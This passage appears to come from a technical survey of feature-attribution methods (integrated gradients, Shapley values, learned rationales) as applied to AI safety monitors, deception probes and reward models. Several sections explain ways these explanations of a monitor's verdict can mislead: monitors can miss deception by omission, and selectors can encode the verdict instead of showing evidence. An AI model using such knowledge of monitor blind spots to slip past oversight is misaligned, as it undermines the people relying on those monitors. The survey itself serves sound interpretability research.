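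Integrated gradients divides that 0.98 equally, which explains how the signs together moved the monitor from "honest" to "deceptive". A sign's share then depends on which other signs are present. On its own, $a$ would get 0.96, but adding $b$ cuts this to 0.49, although $a$ is still equally strong evidence. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a similar example for DeepLIFT, their method for dividing the difference between an output and a reference output. When the logit is $x_1 + x_2$, an input of $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$ gives $x_1$ a contribution of 0.5 to the probability. Raising both inputs to 100 lowers the contribution of $x_1$ to 0.25. They therefore recommend attributing the logit rather than the probability.

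The logit attribution of 8 measures how much evidence a sign adds to the monitor's logit, and it is the same with or without the other sign. In this linear case, it also shows whether the verdict would stay the same without that sign. The logit would be 12 − 8 = 4, which is still above 0, the logit at which the probability is one half, so the verdict would not change.

This advice conflicts with Lerma and Lucas, who prefer probabilities for integrated gradients. Their main reason is that adding the same constant to every softmax logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This reason doesn't apply to a single logit. For a monitor, the logit is therefore the better default for questions about evidence. For questions about the verdict, it is better to remove parts of the input and measure the change in probability.

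### Saturation before the last step

In a softmax with many classes, the gradient of a probability vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Using the logit instead avoids this but reintroduces an arbitrary shift shared by all classes. Shrikumar and colleagues remove the shift by subtracting the average contribution over all classes. A sigmoid's gradient vanishes in the same way, but its logit has no shared shift to remove.

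A reward model has a linear last layer and so no final squashing, but its earlier layers can still saturate. Suppose a reward includes a bonus of 3 for citing a source, and a second citation adds nothing:

$$r = 3 \min(a + b,\, 1)$$

With two citations, the gradient is zero for both, and removing either one leaves the reward unchanged. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline assigns 1.5 to each citation. Changing the target can't help here, because the reward itself is flat.

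Image networks do saturate this early. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, took thirty ImageNet photographs and brightened each gradually from black to normal. For most of them, the probability of the predicted class had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores before the softmax and the activations of intermediate layers also levelled off. In a photograph of a reflex camera, the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability of "reflex camera" slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997, so the largest gradients were mostly on pixels that didn't matter to the prediction.

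Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features vanish only after the network has learned them well. Something similar could happen in a reward model. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ between two rewards has magnitude $\sigma(-\Delta)$. At a gap of 5 this is only 0.007, so training does little to make further evidence raise the reward. However, experiments that brighten photographs can't establish that this saturation occurs in reward models that read text.

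### Integrated gradients as a remedy

Sundararajan and colleagues also use a one-line function to motivate integrated gradients. Let $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at the input is 0 even though $x$ caused the whole change. Integrated gradients integrates the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, which includes the slope, so it attributes the full change of 1 to $x$. The gradient alone violates a requirement they call *sensitivity*: if the baseline and the input differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.

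Completeness guarantees sensitivity for any path, but different paths divide the total differently. In the two-sign monitor, a path that switches on $a$ first and $b$ second attributes a probability increase of 0.96 to $a$ and 0.02 to $b$. The straight path gives them equal attributions, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only path that always does so for interchangeable inputs. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four sets of conditions that each single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. All of these results assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

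In practice, the flat part of the path can dominate the result. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) computed integrated gradients for the correct class's logit on 2,500 ImageNet pictures. They split each path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total change. In Inception-v3, this point came on average 28% of the way along the path. The attributions from the rest of the path add up to a tenth of the total, but as a vector they were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first part. The final map was more similar to the map from the flat part (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the map from the steep part (0.63).

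This is possible because completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. Along the flat stretch, the pixels' gradients stay far from zero but cancel one another, and the stretch is long enough for them to accumulate. Miglani and colleagues used only the steep part. In all three networks they tested, the resulting pixel rankings matched the effect of deleting pixels on the logit better than the full method's rankings did. They also advise plotting the output along the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates on the stretch where the logit changes, and *IG2* (2024) changes both the path and the baseline.

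Using the probability as the target instead of the logit can reduce noise, because the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the gradients when $p$ is near 0 or 1. But the resulting attributions describe the part of the path where the probability is far from both 0 and 1. In the two-sign example, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95 between 7% and 43% of the way along the path. The inputs there contain each sign only partly, whereas a real answer either cites a nonexistent source or doesn't.

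Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolate another problem with these in-between inputs. They took a function of two inputs that is flat apart from one bump, explained its value at a fixed point, and moved the bump in a circle around the baseline. The bump never came near the fixed point, but the attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. They call such effects shadows.

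Their alternative replaces each point on the path with a probability distribution over inputs, which starts as broad as the data and narrows around the input. The attributions still add up exactly, but to the change in the model's average output between the first and last distributions, which is not quite the model's output on the input. Averaging weakened the shadows without eliminating them. Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on images and tables of numbers. Text is harder, because it has no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel.

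*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline distorts attributions for language models because part of the path resembles no real text. This conclusion rests on a comparison with the paper's own method, without known correct attributions to check against. The concern still applies to reward models and probes, since they are usually built on language models of this kind.

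### Completeness as a budget

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. This difference can be close to zero. The following numbers are invented.

| Model and target | Blank input | Actual input | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-class classifier, probability of "greyhound" | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| Monitor, probability of "harmful", flagged message | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
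| Monitor, probability of "safe", ordinary message | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Monitor, logit of "safe", ordinary message | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

With 1,000 classes, the average class probability on a blank picture is 0.001, so nearly every confident prediction has a large budget. With two classes, one verdict must start at 0.5 or higher on a blank input and can gain at most another 0.5. Most monitors should classify an empty message as safe, so a "safe" verdict leaves almost nothing to attribute. Switching to the logit helps only a little, because the budget for the safe verdict is 0.7, compared with 7.4 for the flagged message.

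Individual attributions can be large even when the budget is small. In the question "How do I kill a Python process?", the word "kill" might contribute −5 to the logit of "safe" and "Python process" +5.7. These add up to only 0.7, but they show that the monitor used the context. In "Good morning", the two words might contribute 0.3 and 0.4, which also add up to 0.7, although nothing interesting happened in the monitor.

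Rescaling erases this distinction. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both pictures and text, divides each token's absolute attribution by the sum of all the absolute attributions. For a monitor, this would give "kill" 47% and "Good" 43%, and the two charts would look much the same. A common measure of numerical error also becomes very large when the budget is close to zero, because it divides the gap between the attributions' sum and the budget by the budget.

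A better baseline for explaining a "safe" verdict is a message that the monitor flags. If "How do I kill my neighbor?" has a 0.03 probability of being safe, the total to attribute for the Python question is 0.96 in probability or 8.1 in logit, and it goes to the words that differ between the two messages.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in medicine, where a disease can consist of something missing (*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*). In some disorders of the esophagus, pressure recordings lack the normal waves. An all-zero baseline also lacks them, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero exactly where the disease shows. Deception by omission would pose the same problem for a monitor, because an answer that leaves out a crucial fact has no words stating it to highlight, and a blank baseline leaves the fact out too.

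The usual advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero is also ambiguous for a monitor, because the score can be a probability or a logit. A probability near zero means the monitor confidently classifies the baseline as safe, whereas a logit of zero means it gives safe and unsafe equal probability. Attributions explain why the monitor flagged a message instead of clearing it if the baseline's probability is near zero, and why the message's probability is above 0.5 if the baseline's logit is zero.

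### A reward has no natural zero

With a reward, we can't even use an undecided baseline, because no particular score separates good replies from bad ones. Suppose a reply has a reward of 1.5 (an invented number, as before).

| Baseline | Reward of the baseline | Total to attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Padding tokens instead of both prompt and reply | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Empty reply to the same prompt | −3.0 | 4.5 |
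| Average reply to the same prompt | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The words of a decent reply seem to do harm on balance when the baseline is padding, and seem very valuable when it is an empty reply. All three totals are correct, but each compares the reply with a different baseline.

The first total, against padding, also includes the arbitrary prompt-dependent shift. If the model adds 5 to the score of every reply to this prompt, that total changes from −0.6 to 4.4. The other two totals stay the same because their baselines keep the prompt.

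Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, treat this as a general problem of regression (predicting a quantity instead of a class). They argue that the user must supply a reference value as part of the question, because a regression model lacks the decision boundary that serves as the reference for explaining a classifier.

They illustrate this with an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values credit the first bidder with 650 and the second with 450. If the seller values the item at 1,000 and won't sell for less, the baseline becomes 1,000, and the first bidder gets all the credit for the extra 100.

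Integrated gradients and Shapley values need a reference *input*, not just a reference value, because subtracting 1,000 from the output leaves every gradient and every difference unchanged. Usually many inputs have the right output. A reply with a reward of 0.8 might be a shorter version of the reply in question or a ruder one, and each leads to a different explanation. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several such inputs. Another option is to raise all outputs below the reference value to that value, so that the original baseline still works.

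For layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs no reference input, they rewrite the network's last layers around the reference value without changing its predictions. On five small datasets, the method's squared error, measured against Shapley values, was on average 22% lower than that of rescaling the original explanation to the new total. The error was still 12% to 61% of that of random attributions with the correct total, so the method is a rough approximation.

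Their larger demonstration uses a network that estimates age from photographs. Every part of a 96-year-old's face contributed to the estimate when the reference age was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes did when it was 80. The nearby reference shows more about what distinguishes this face from others of a similar age. By analogy, comparing a good reply with an empty one mostly shows that the reward model scores text above no text.

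Letzgus and colleagues also stress that complete attributions keep the unit of the prediction, such as years or dollars. For rewards, only differences have a unit. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward difference of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of being preferred by $e^\Delta$, so a phrase with an attribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that people prefer the reply to its baseline.

### What each baseline compares the input with

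Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The common candidates correspond to different answers.

| Baseline | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero embedding | What moved the output away from its value at the origin? | The origin is arbitrary and corresponds to no text |
| Mean embedding or activation | How does this input differ from the average? | The average corresponds to no text either |
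| Padding or mask token | What did these words add to a text without words? | Most language models haven't learned to read it as absence |
| Matched counterexample | Why this score and not that of a nearly identical text? | Anything the two texts share gets nothing |
| Average over a dataset | Why this score and not a typical one? | The answer changes with the dataset |

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows that an all-zero baseline can be arbitrary. The paper takes a network that reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and makes a copy that expects values from −1 to 0, changing only the first layer's biases. The two networks make identical predictions, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline explains them differently, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. Using black as the baseline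 for both fixed this, but not when a checkerboard was added to every image instead of a constant. The same problem arises in text models that add a learned position vector to each word's embedding. Adding a constant vector to all the word embeddings and subtracting it from all the position vectors leaves the predictions the same but changes what a zero embedding means.

**Mean.** The mean is a more natural choice for a linear probe, where integrated gradients reduces to $w_j(h_j - h'_j)$ for activation $j$ and the baseline $h'$ is the only thing left to choose. An apparently attractive alternative is the nearest point at which the probe is undecided. That point is $h' = h - zw/\lVert w\rVert^2$, and activation $j$ then gets

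$$\phi_j = z \, \frac{w_j^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Each activation's share is now the same for every input, so the explanation contains no information about the input except its score, even though it is complete and starts from a neutral baseline.

**Padding and mask tokens.** *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline can't be pure absence, because the network has to be able to take it as input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids much of the problem by using a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask comes to mean "no information here". The paper notes that ordinary next-token models have no trained equivalent. A precaution that works for any chat model is to keep the template around the user's message and replace only the message, as *Real Images, Worse Judgments*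 does, so that the attributions don't mix the effect of the words with the effect of a broken format.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared zero, mean, padding and mask baselines on a model that outputs a single score for how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The baselines' own scores differed, and those of the padding and mean baselines also varied with text length, so the attributions for two texts with equal scores could add up to different totals. The baselines' word rankings still did about equally well in deletion tests. The mask baseline did slightly but consistently worse, although the underlying model was trained with masks. This may be because such models see only a few masks at a time in training, never a text made entirely of masks.

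This suggests that the baseline matters more for totals than for rankings, at least in one model whose scale has a meaningful zero. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) found much larger effects on tabular data, where attributions from some baselines rarely separated important features from unimportant ones.

**Matched counterexamples.** Geiger and colleagues want a baseline to be neutral, realistic and close to the input, such as a counterexample showing the same patient's scan without the disease. They prove that using a perfect counterexample as the baseline puts all the attribution on the features that differ, and that the upper limit on the error for an imperfect one shrinks as it gets closer to the perfect one. On three medical datasets, computer-generated counterexamples gave better attributions than the usual baselines.

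The first proof offers limited reassurance. A feature that is the same in both inputs gets zero attribution because $x_i - x'_i = 0$, whatever the model does with it. Suppose a deception monitor reacts to a lie only when the answer is in a formal tone. If the person who built the pair made both answers formal, the tone gets no credit even though the monitor depends on it. Preference pairs are also harder to use in practice, because their two replies rarely line up word for word and integrated gradients needs a counterpart for every token. Small edits to one reply therefore work better than two independent replies.

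**Averages over a dataset.** Expected gradients, the method of *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), averages integrated gradients over many baselines, each a real example from the dataset. The attributions add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on those examples. Each baseline is realistic, though the points between it and the input need not be.

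With two classes, the examples can come from just one of them. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) does this for particle collisions, where a network separates a rare signal from background events. Its baseline is the average over the background, so the attributions show what makes an event look like signal. The paper computes this average both with all kinds of background weighted equally and with each weighted by how often it occurs in the collider. A monitor's developers face the same choice. An ordinary honest answer scores well below the average for a training set that is half deceptive, so its attributions have to account for a large difference. In real traffic, nearly every answer is honest, so the same answer scores close to the average and there is little difference to attribute.

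## Formal results on degenerate explanations of two-way decisions

Even with a suitable target and baseline, an explanation can be uninformative. A network trained to pick out important words can learn to encode the verdict in which words it picks. Shapley values involve no such training, but they can give the most credit to an input that isn't needed for the verdict. And if a verdict rests on the absence of warning signs, no method can find a word in the text that supports it.

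### A comma for "safe", a full stop for "deceptive"

Some methods learn to produce explanations using two networks. A selector takes the whole text and keeps a few words, and a predictor gives the verdict using only those words. Developers train the two together to make the predictor accurate, and they present the kept words as the explanation.

In this arrangement, the kept words don't have to mean anything. The selector can keep a comma when a message is safe and a full stop when it is deceptive, and the predictor only has to learn this code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this degeneration and gives an even simpler code, keeping the first word for one class and the last word for the other.

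The paper also presents a likely real case. An older model of this kind, trained to judge whether a review praised a beer's appearance, tended to keep color words such as "dark-brown/black color" and to discard "thick lacing". Most reviews begin with the color, so some colors could stand for "positive" and others for "negative". But color can also be a reason to like a beer, so the example is suggestive at best.

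A more telling test gave the selector the verdict of a classifier that had read the full review. The predictor then reached 87.0% accuracy from the kept words, almost the same as the 87.1% possible with the full text. But another network, trained only on the *discarded* words, reached 85.8%, so the selector had left most of the evidence behind. The proposed remedy is to penalize the selector when the discarded words are informative. In terms of entropy $H$, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$, the requirement is

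$$H(Y \mid \text{discarded words}) \ge H(Y \mid \text{kept words}) + h$$

for some positive margin $h$. With this penalty, accuracy from the discarded words fell to 73.6%, and the predictor lost less than two points. On longer reviews, the share of kept words that human annotators had also marked rose from 68% to 86%.

### What a code costs

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the best selector never keeps more than one feature if the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than input features, and training favors short selections. In their example, the selector keeps a single pixel of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identifies the digit with 96% accuracy because the pixel's position encodes the class.

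Identifying one of two classes takes 1 bit, and identifying one of 1,000 takes about 10. Choosing one position out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so the choice of a single position in a long text or an ordinary photograph can encode the class in either case. In a 20-word message, keeping one word conveys only 4.3 bits, so encoding one of 1,000 classes would require keeping three words (1,140 possible choices). Having few classes therefore makes encoding easier, especially in short texts, but it is also possible with many classes.

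The beer paper's experiments fit this. In a task with 19 classes, a selector that knew the verdict also discarded much of the evidence. The discarded words gave 57% accuracy, compared with 29% under the penalty. Predicting a beer's numerical rating instead of a two-way label gave somewhat better explanations from the same older model: 90% of the kept words matched the annotators' choices, against 86%. The paper attributes this to the finer feedback from a numerical target. This is mildly encouraging for reward models, but explanations of a score can also be degenerate. A selection needs only 3 bits to encode eight levels of reward, and Jethani and colleagues extend their result to selections that convey a probability.

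### Defining and detecting encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a statistical condition. Let $x_v$ be the values of the kept inputs, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chose exactly those inputs and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

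That is, the label $y$ still depends on the selector's choice after we know what the kept inputs contain.

In one example from Jethani and colleagues, three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each show 0 or 1. The label copies $a$ when $c = 1$ and copies $b$ when $c = 0$, with a 10% chance of error. A selector shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. Someone who knows this rule and sees $a = 1$ can predict a label of 1 with 90% confidence. The value $a = 1$ alone justifies only 70%, because half the time the label copies $b$. The other 20 percentage points come from $c$, which the explanation never shows. They call inputs like $c$ control-flow features and prove that training for short explanations drops them.

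A language model can do the same when asked to explain itself. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, movie reviews with two adjectives, one for the reviewer's day and one for the movie. A second sentence either left the adjectives as written or instructed the reader to swap them. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment and for *all* the words it based its choice on. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was correct. A monitor that quotes the "suspicious words" behind its verdict could omit context in the same way.

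Common tests of explanations do not detect this. ROAR, for example, removes the highlighted inputs, trains a new model on the rest, and gives the explanation a high score if the new model does badly. In the coin example, the remaining coins carry no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the highest score. *Don't be fooled* (2023) adds that retrained models can learn to infer the label from the positions of the removed inputs.

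Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains its evaluator on random subsets of the input, so the evaluator has no code to learn. Puli and colleagues prove that only a non-encoding explanation can get the best possible score, but that score may be unattainable when explanations have to be short. If an explanation can show only one coin, the encoding selector has an average log-likelihood of −0.44, better than the −0.69 of an explanation that always shows $c$. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) passed EVAL-X on real movie reviews by choosing words that correlate with the label to be encoded. Ten words were enough, with an accuracy of 83.7%.

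Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the dependence in their definition. With a large enough penalty, every non-encoding explanation ranks above every encoding one, which they confirm on simulated data and on pictures of cats and dogs. But the penalty also ranks "always show $c$" above the selector that shows the coin in use. The constant explanation is non-encoding but useless, so a good rank on this test is not evidence that an explanation is useful.

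### Do gradients and Shapley values encode?

Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are computed from fixed formulas, without training a selector alongside a predictor, so a comma code can't develop. But people often look only at the few highest-scoring words, and Puli and colleagues' definition counts these shortened rankings as explanations.

In the coin example, the shortened Shapley ranking is the encoding selector. If we ignore the 10% error and average over all coin values, the coin in use gets an absolute score of 0.375 and the idle coin gets 0.125. Coin $c$ gets 0.25 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they are equal. Showing only the largest score therefore shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Even the full map gives $c$ a score of 0 when $a = b$, although $a$ and $c$ together would be enough to fix the output.

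### An irrelevant input with the highest Shapley value

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes the same three-input function among its counterexamples and compares Shapley values with a logical standard. A set of inputs is *sufficient* if fixing them guarantees the verdict, whatever values the others take. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

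Their most striking example has four inputs. As an illustration, suppose a monitor compares an AI's answer with three records. Each of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1 if the corresponding record agrees with the answer, and $x_4$ is 1 if the answer states a fact rather than an opinion. The monitor flags a factual answer if exactly one record contradicts it. If more than one does, the monitor treats the records as unreliable and doesn't flag the answer. A 1 in the table means the monitor flags the answer.

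| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_4 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_4 = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The monitor doesn't flag a factual answer that is in bold and agrees with all three records. The three agreeing records guarantee this verdict whether $x_4$ is 0 or 1, and no other minimal set of features does, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. But the Shapley values are −0.12 for each record and 0.17 for $x_4$.

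With nothing else fixed, setting $x_4$ to 1 raises the share of flagged answers from 3/16 to 3/8. With one or two agreeing records already fixed, it raises the share from 1/4 to 1/2. With all three fixed, it changes nothing. The four increases are therefore 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which average to about 0.17.

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are unfit for explanation, which goes further than their example supports. Factual answers really are more likely to be flagged, and $x_4$ would matter again if even one record disagreed. The example does show that the top-ranked input is not always the main reason for a particular verdict.

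They prove that such functions exist for any number of inputs from four upwards, but prove much less about how common they are. For the milder failure, in which an irrelevant input gets a nonzero score, their lower bound is roughly 1 in 256 functions of four inputs and 1 in 65,536 functions of five. They call the bounds loose, and their exhaustive search of small functions in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found the failures fairly common. Neither the bounds nor the search shows how often a trained monitor behaves like this.

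That earlier paper also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on decision trees from six datasets. The software ranked all the inputs in the correct order in 113 of 3,200 cases. So approximation error can make a ranking wrong even if one accepts Shapley values as the definition of importance.

A reward model's continuous output doesn't rule out these failures. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends them to regression, including models whose output can't change abruptly and models that are differentiable any number of times. These results also prove only that bad cases exist.

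### Changing the game

Shapley values divide up whatever quantity one puts into the formula, so the obvious response is to choose a better quantity. An older dispute is over how to fill in missing inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing them from their overall distribution, regardless of the inputs already fixed. The alternative, drawing them from their distribution conditional on the fixed inputs, can credit an input that the model ignores but that correlates with one it uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both choices cause problems, since the first feeds the model unrealistic combinations of inputs. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to at least state which version they computed. The choice makes no difference in the four-input example, because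 the inputs are independent and the two versions coincide.

A more radical change is to stop averaging the output. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failures to the quantity being divided, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces it with one based on whether the fixed inputs are sufficient for the verdict. If we score a sufficient set 1 and any other set 0, the irrelevant input gets nothing:

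| Quantity that the Shapley formula divides | Each record | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average output over all inputs | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Output with missing inputs set to 0 | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| Output with missing inputs taken from a flagged answer (average of all three) | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1 if the fixed inputs are sufficient, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Using flagged messages as baselines, as advised earlier, also works here, but not in every case. In another of Huang and Marques-Silva's four-input tables, the same procedure gives an irrelevant input a score of 1/18.

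*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes that a corrected score should be zero exactly when an input is irrelevant, and shouldn't depend on which numbers represent the classes. The second requirement is easier to meet for two-way decisions, because replacing 0 and 1 with any other two numbers only rescales ordinary Shapley values or reverses their signs, whereas renumbering three classes can change the ranking.

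The sufficiency game is hard to apply to text. One reason is computation. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant inputs would also settle which inputs are relevant, a problem with no known fast algorithm even for some fairly simple logical circuits. The definition causes a worse problem. If the other words of a message can be anything at all, fixing the whole message may be the only way to guarantee the verdict. Each of its $n$ words then gets $1/n$, which is as uninformative as the explanations the game was meant to correct. To avoid this, an analyst has to limit the permitted replacements, which brings back the choice of baseline. For a reward, the analyst also has to decide how much the score may move before it counts as changed.

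### Evidence for one side only

Suppose a monitor flags a message if it contains any of ten suspicious phrases. We can explain a flag by highlighting the phrase that triggered it. The monitor labels any other message "safe" by default because all ten phrases are missing, so no word in the message is evidence for that label.

If the baseline is an empty message, every attribution is zero because the baseline lacks the phrases too. Shapley values averaged over all combinations of phrases give each missing phrase −0.1, which is correct, but a missing phrase can't be highlighted in the text. A trained selector that has to keep at least one word will keep a meaningless one, so it is almost inevitable that it selects the comma to explain "safe".

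An explanation that highlights nothing when no suspicious phrase is found still fails Puli and colleagues' test. It contains no values from the message, but the reader can infer from it that the message is safe. All of that information comes from the selection, which is encoding by their definition. To establish that a message is safe without encoding, an explanation would have to show every place where a suspicious phrase could have been, which for ordinary text means the entire message, whereas for a flagged message the phrase is enough. Short non-encoding explanations are therefore possible for flagged messages but not for safe ones, and a better attribution method will not change that.

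A classifier with many classes can also have a default, such as "none of these relations" in the 19-class task. With two classes, though, the default may account for half the labels in a test set and nearly all the messages in real use. A reward model that mostly deducts points for flaws has the same problem with the replies it scores highest. A deception probe might well respond to positive signs of honesty, so whether a particular monitor is one-sided is an empirical question.

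One check is to include inputs known to be irrelevant and see whether anything scores higher. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, use such inputs as a reference in datasets built from logical rules. In their earlier experiments, many methods gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero, so faint highlights on a "safe" message may be noise. Every method they analyzed sometimes missed information needed for the classification. The order of the scores also tended to carry information about the class, which is another reason not to assume that fixed formulas are free of encoding.

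They also recommend scoring pairs of inputs, because scores for single inputs can't distinguish some logical rules. Suppose one monitor flags a message only if two signs are both present, and another flags it if either is. We explain a message with neither sign, using a message with both as the baseline. Shapley values give each missing sign −0.5 under both rules. Yet one missing sign is enough to clear the message under the first rule, while the second requires both to be missing. The interaction between the signs is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. It is +1 under the first rule and −1 under the second.

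## Controlled experiments on image classifiers and regression networks

Small invented functions show that an attribution can be wrong, but not how often this happens in trained networks. To measure that, researchers need to know already which features a network uses, so they usually plant one in the data. In one experiment, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigned the labels of its pictures so that the original content no longer predicted them, then added something like a watermark to the pictures of one class. A network with over 95% accuracy had to be using the watermark, so a correct map would put nearly all of its attribution there.

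With two classes, this design also makes one class the default. Pictures in that class have no watermark, so they contain no planted feature for an attribution map to highlight.

### One protocol with two classes and with five

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, planted a shortcut feature in each of two image classification tasks. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, every cat picture had a ball pasted in beside the animal. When it was to classify apples, bananas, corn, peaches and pineapples, the apples always appeared in front of an apple tree. For each task, they trained two kinds of convolutional network, EfficientNet and MobileNet, once with the shortcut and once without it.

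The networks learned the shortcuts. The biased EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 99% to 74% when the balls were missing and from 97% to 77% on fruit with varied backgrounds.

Schaaf and colleagues then checked four attribution methods in two ways. They first measured the share of each map's total attribution that lay on each object, and by this measure the maps looked right. The share on the cat was 0.2 to 0.5 in the biased networks and 0.7 to 0.9 in the unbiased ones, while the share on the ball was 0.3 to 0.8 in the biased networks and at most about 0.1 in the unbiased ones. For dog pictures, the share on the dog was about as high in the biased networks as in the unbiased ones.

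The second check was a deletion test. It replaced small patches with random noise, starting with the patches that had the highest attributions, and recorded the average fall in the prediction over 100 steps. The results for integrated gradients on the pictures with balls were:

| Network | Cat pictures | Dog pictures | Patches in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, trained with balls | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
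| MobileNet, trained with balls | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet, trained without balls | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, trained without balls | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

In the biased EfficientNet, the maps for dog pictures highlighted the dog, but covering the highlighted pixels with noise had no effect. This is probably because the network's default output was "dog" when there was no ball, and the noise didn't add a ball. The result is an example, in a trained network, of the one-sided evidence described earlier.

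The unbiased networks were also one-sided, but in the opposite direction. Destroying the cat made almost no difference, although nobody had planted a shortcut that would make "cat" the default. So two-class networks may become one-sided without any shortcut in the data, though four networks trained on one pair of animals are weak evidence for a general rule.

The low scores for cats could also be a fault of the deletion test rather than of the maps. A two-class network must classify even a patch of noise as either "cat" or "dog". If these networks tended to classify noise as "cat", covering a cat with noise would leave the output at "cat" even if the map had identified exactly the right pixels. Under either explanation, a deletion test can't confirm that a map of the default class is correct.

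Results on the five-class task looked better. In the unbiased EfficientNet, the deletion scores were about 0.5 to 0.6 for apples and for the average of the other four classes. In the biased EfficientNet, the score for apples was at most 0.07, below the 0.13 for patches in random order. This fits the planted shortcut, because small patches of noise barely change a background that fills the image.

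The experiment doesn't establish that more classes prevent one-sidedness. The average over four classes could hide a default, since it would still be above 0.5 if one class scored 0 and the other three scored 0.7. The two tasks also differ in much more than the number of classes. One uses photographs of animals with a small pasted object, and the other uses fruit placed on chosen backgrounds, with fewer training pictures. A cleaner comparison would use the fruit pictures twice, once with all five labels and once with only "apple" and "not apple".

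### When one label is rare

Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, studied a network that classifies 40 attributes of a face, such as whether the person is smiling or bald. Like a monitor, it computes a single logit $z$ for each attribute, and a positive logit means the attribute is present.

Standard Grad-CAM uses $z$ as its target and discards negative values, so for a face that the network classifies as "not bald", it shows only the evidence for baldness. Zhang, Bieri and Günther replaced the target with $|z|$, which equals $-z$ when the prediction is negative. In their example pictures, this moved the maps for negative predictions from various unexpected regions to the part of the face where the attribute would be. A signed map wouldn't need this change because it keeps the negative values.

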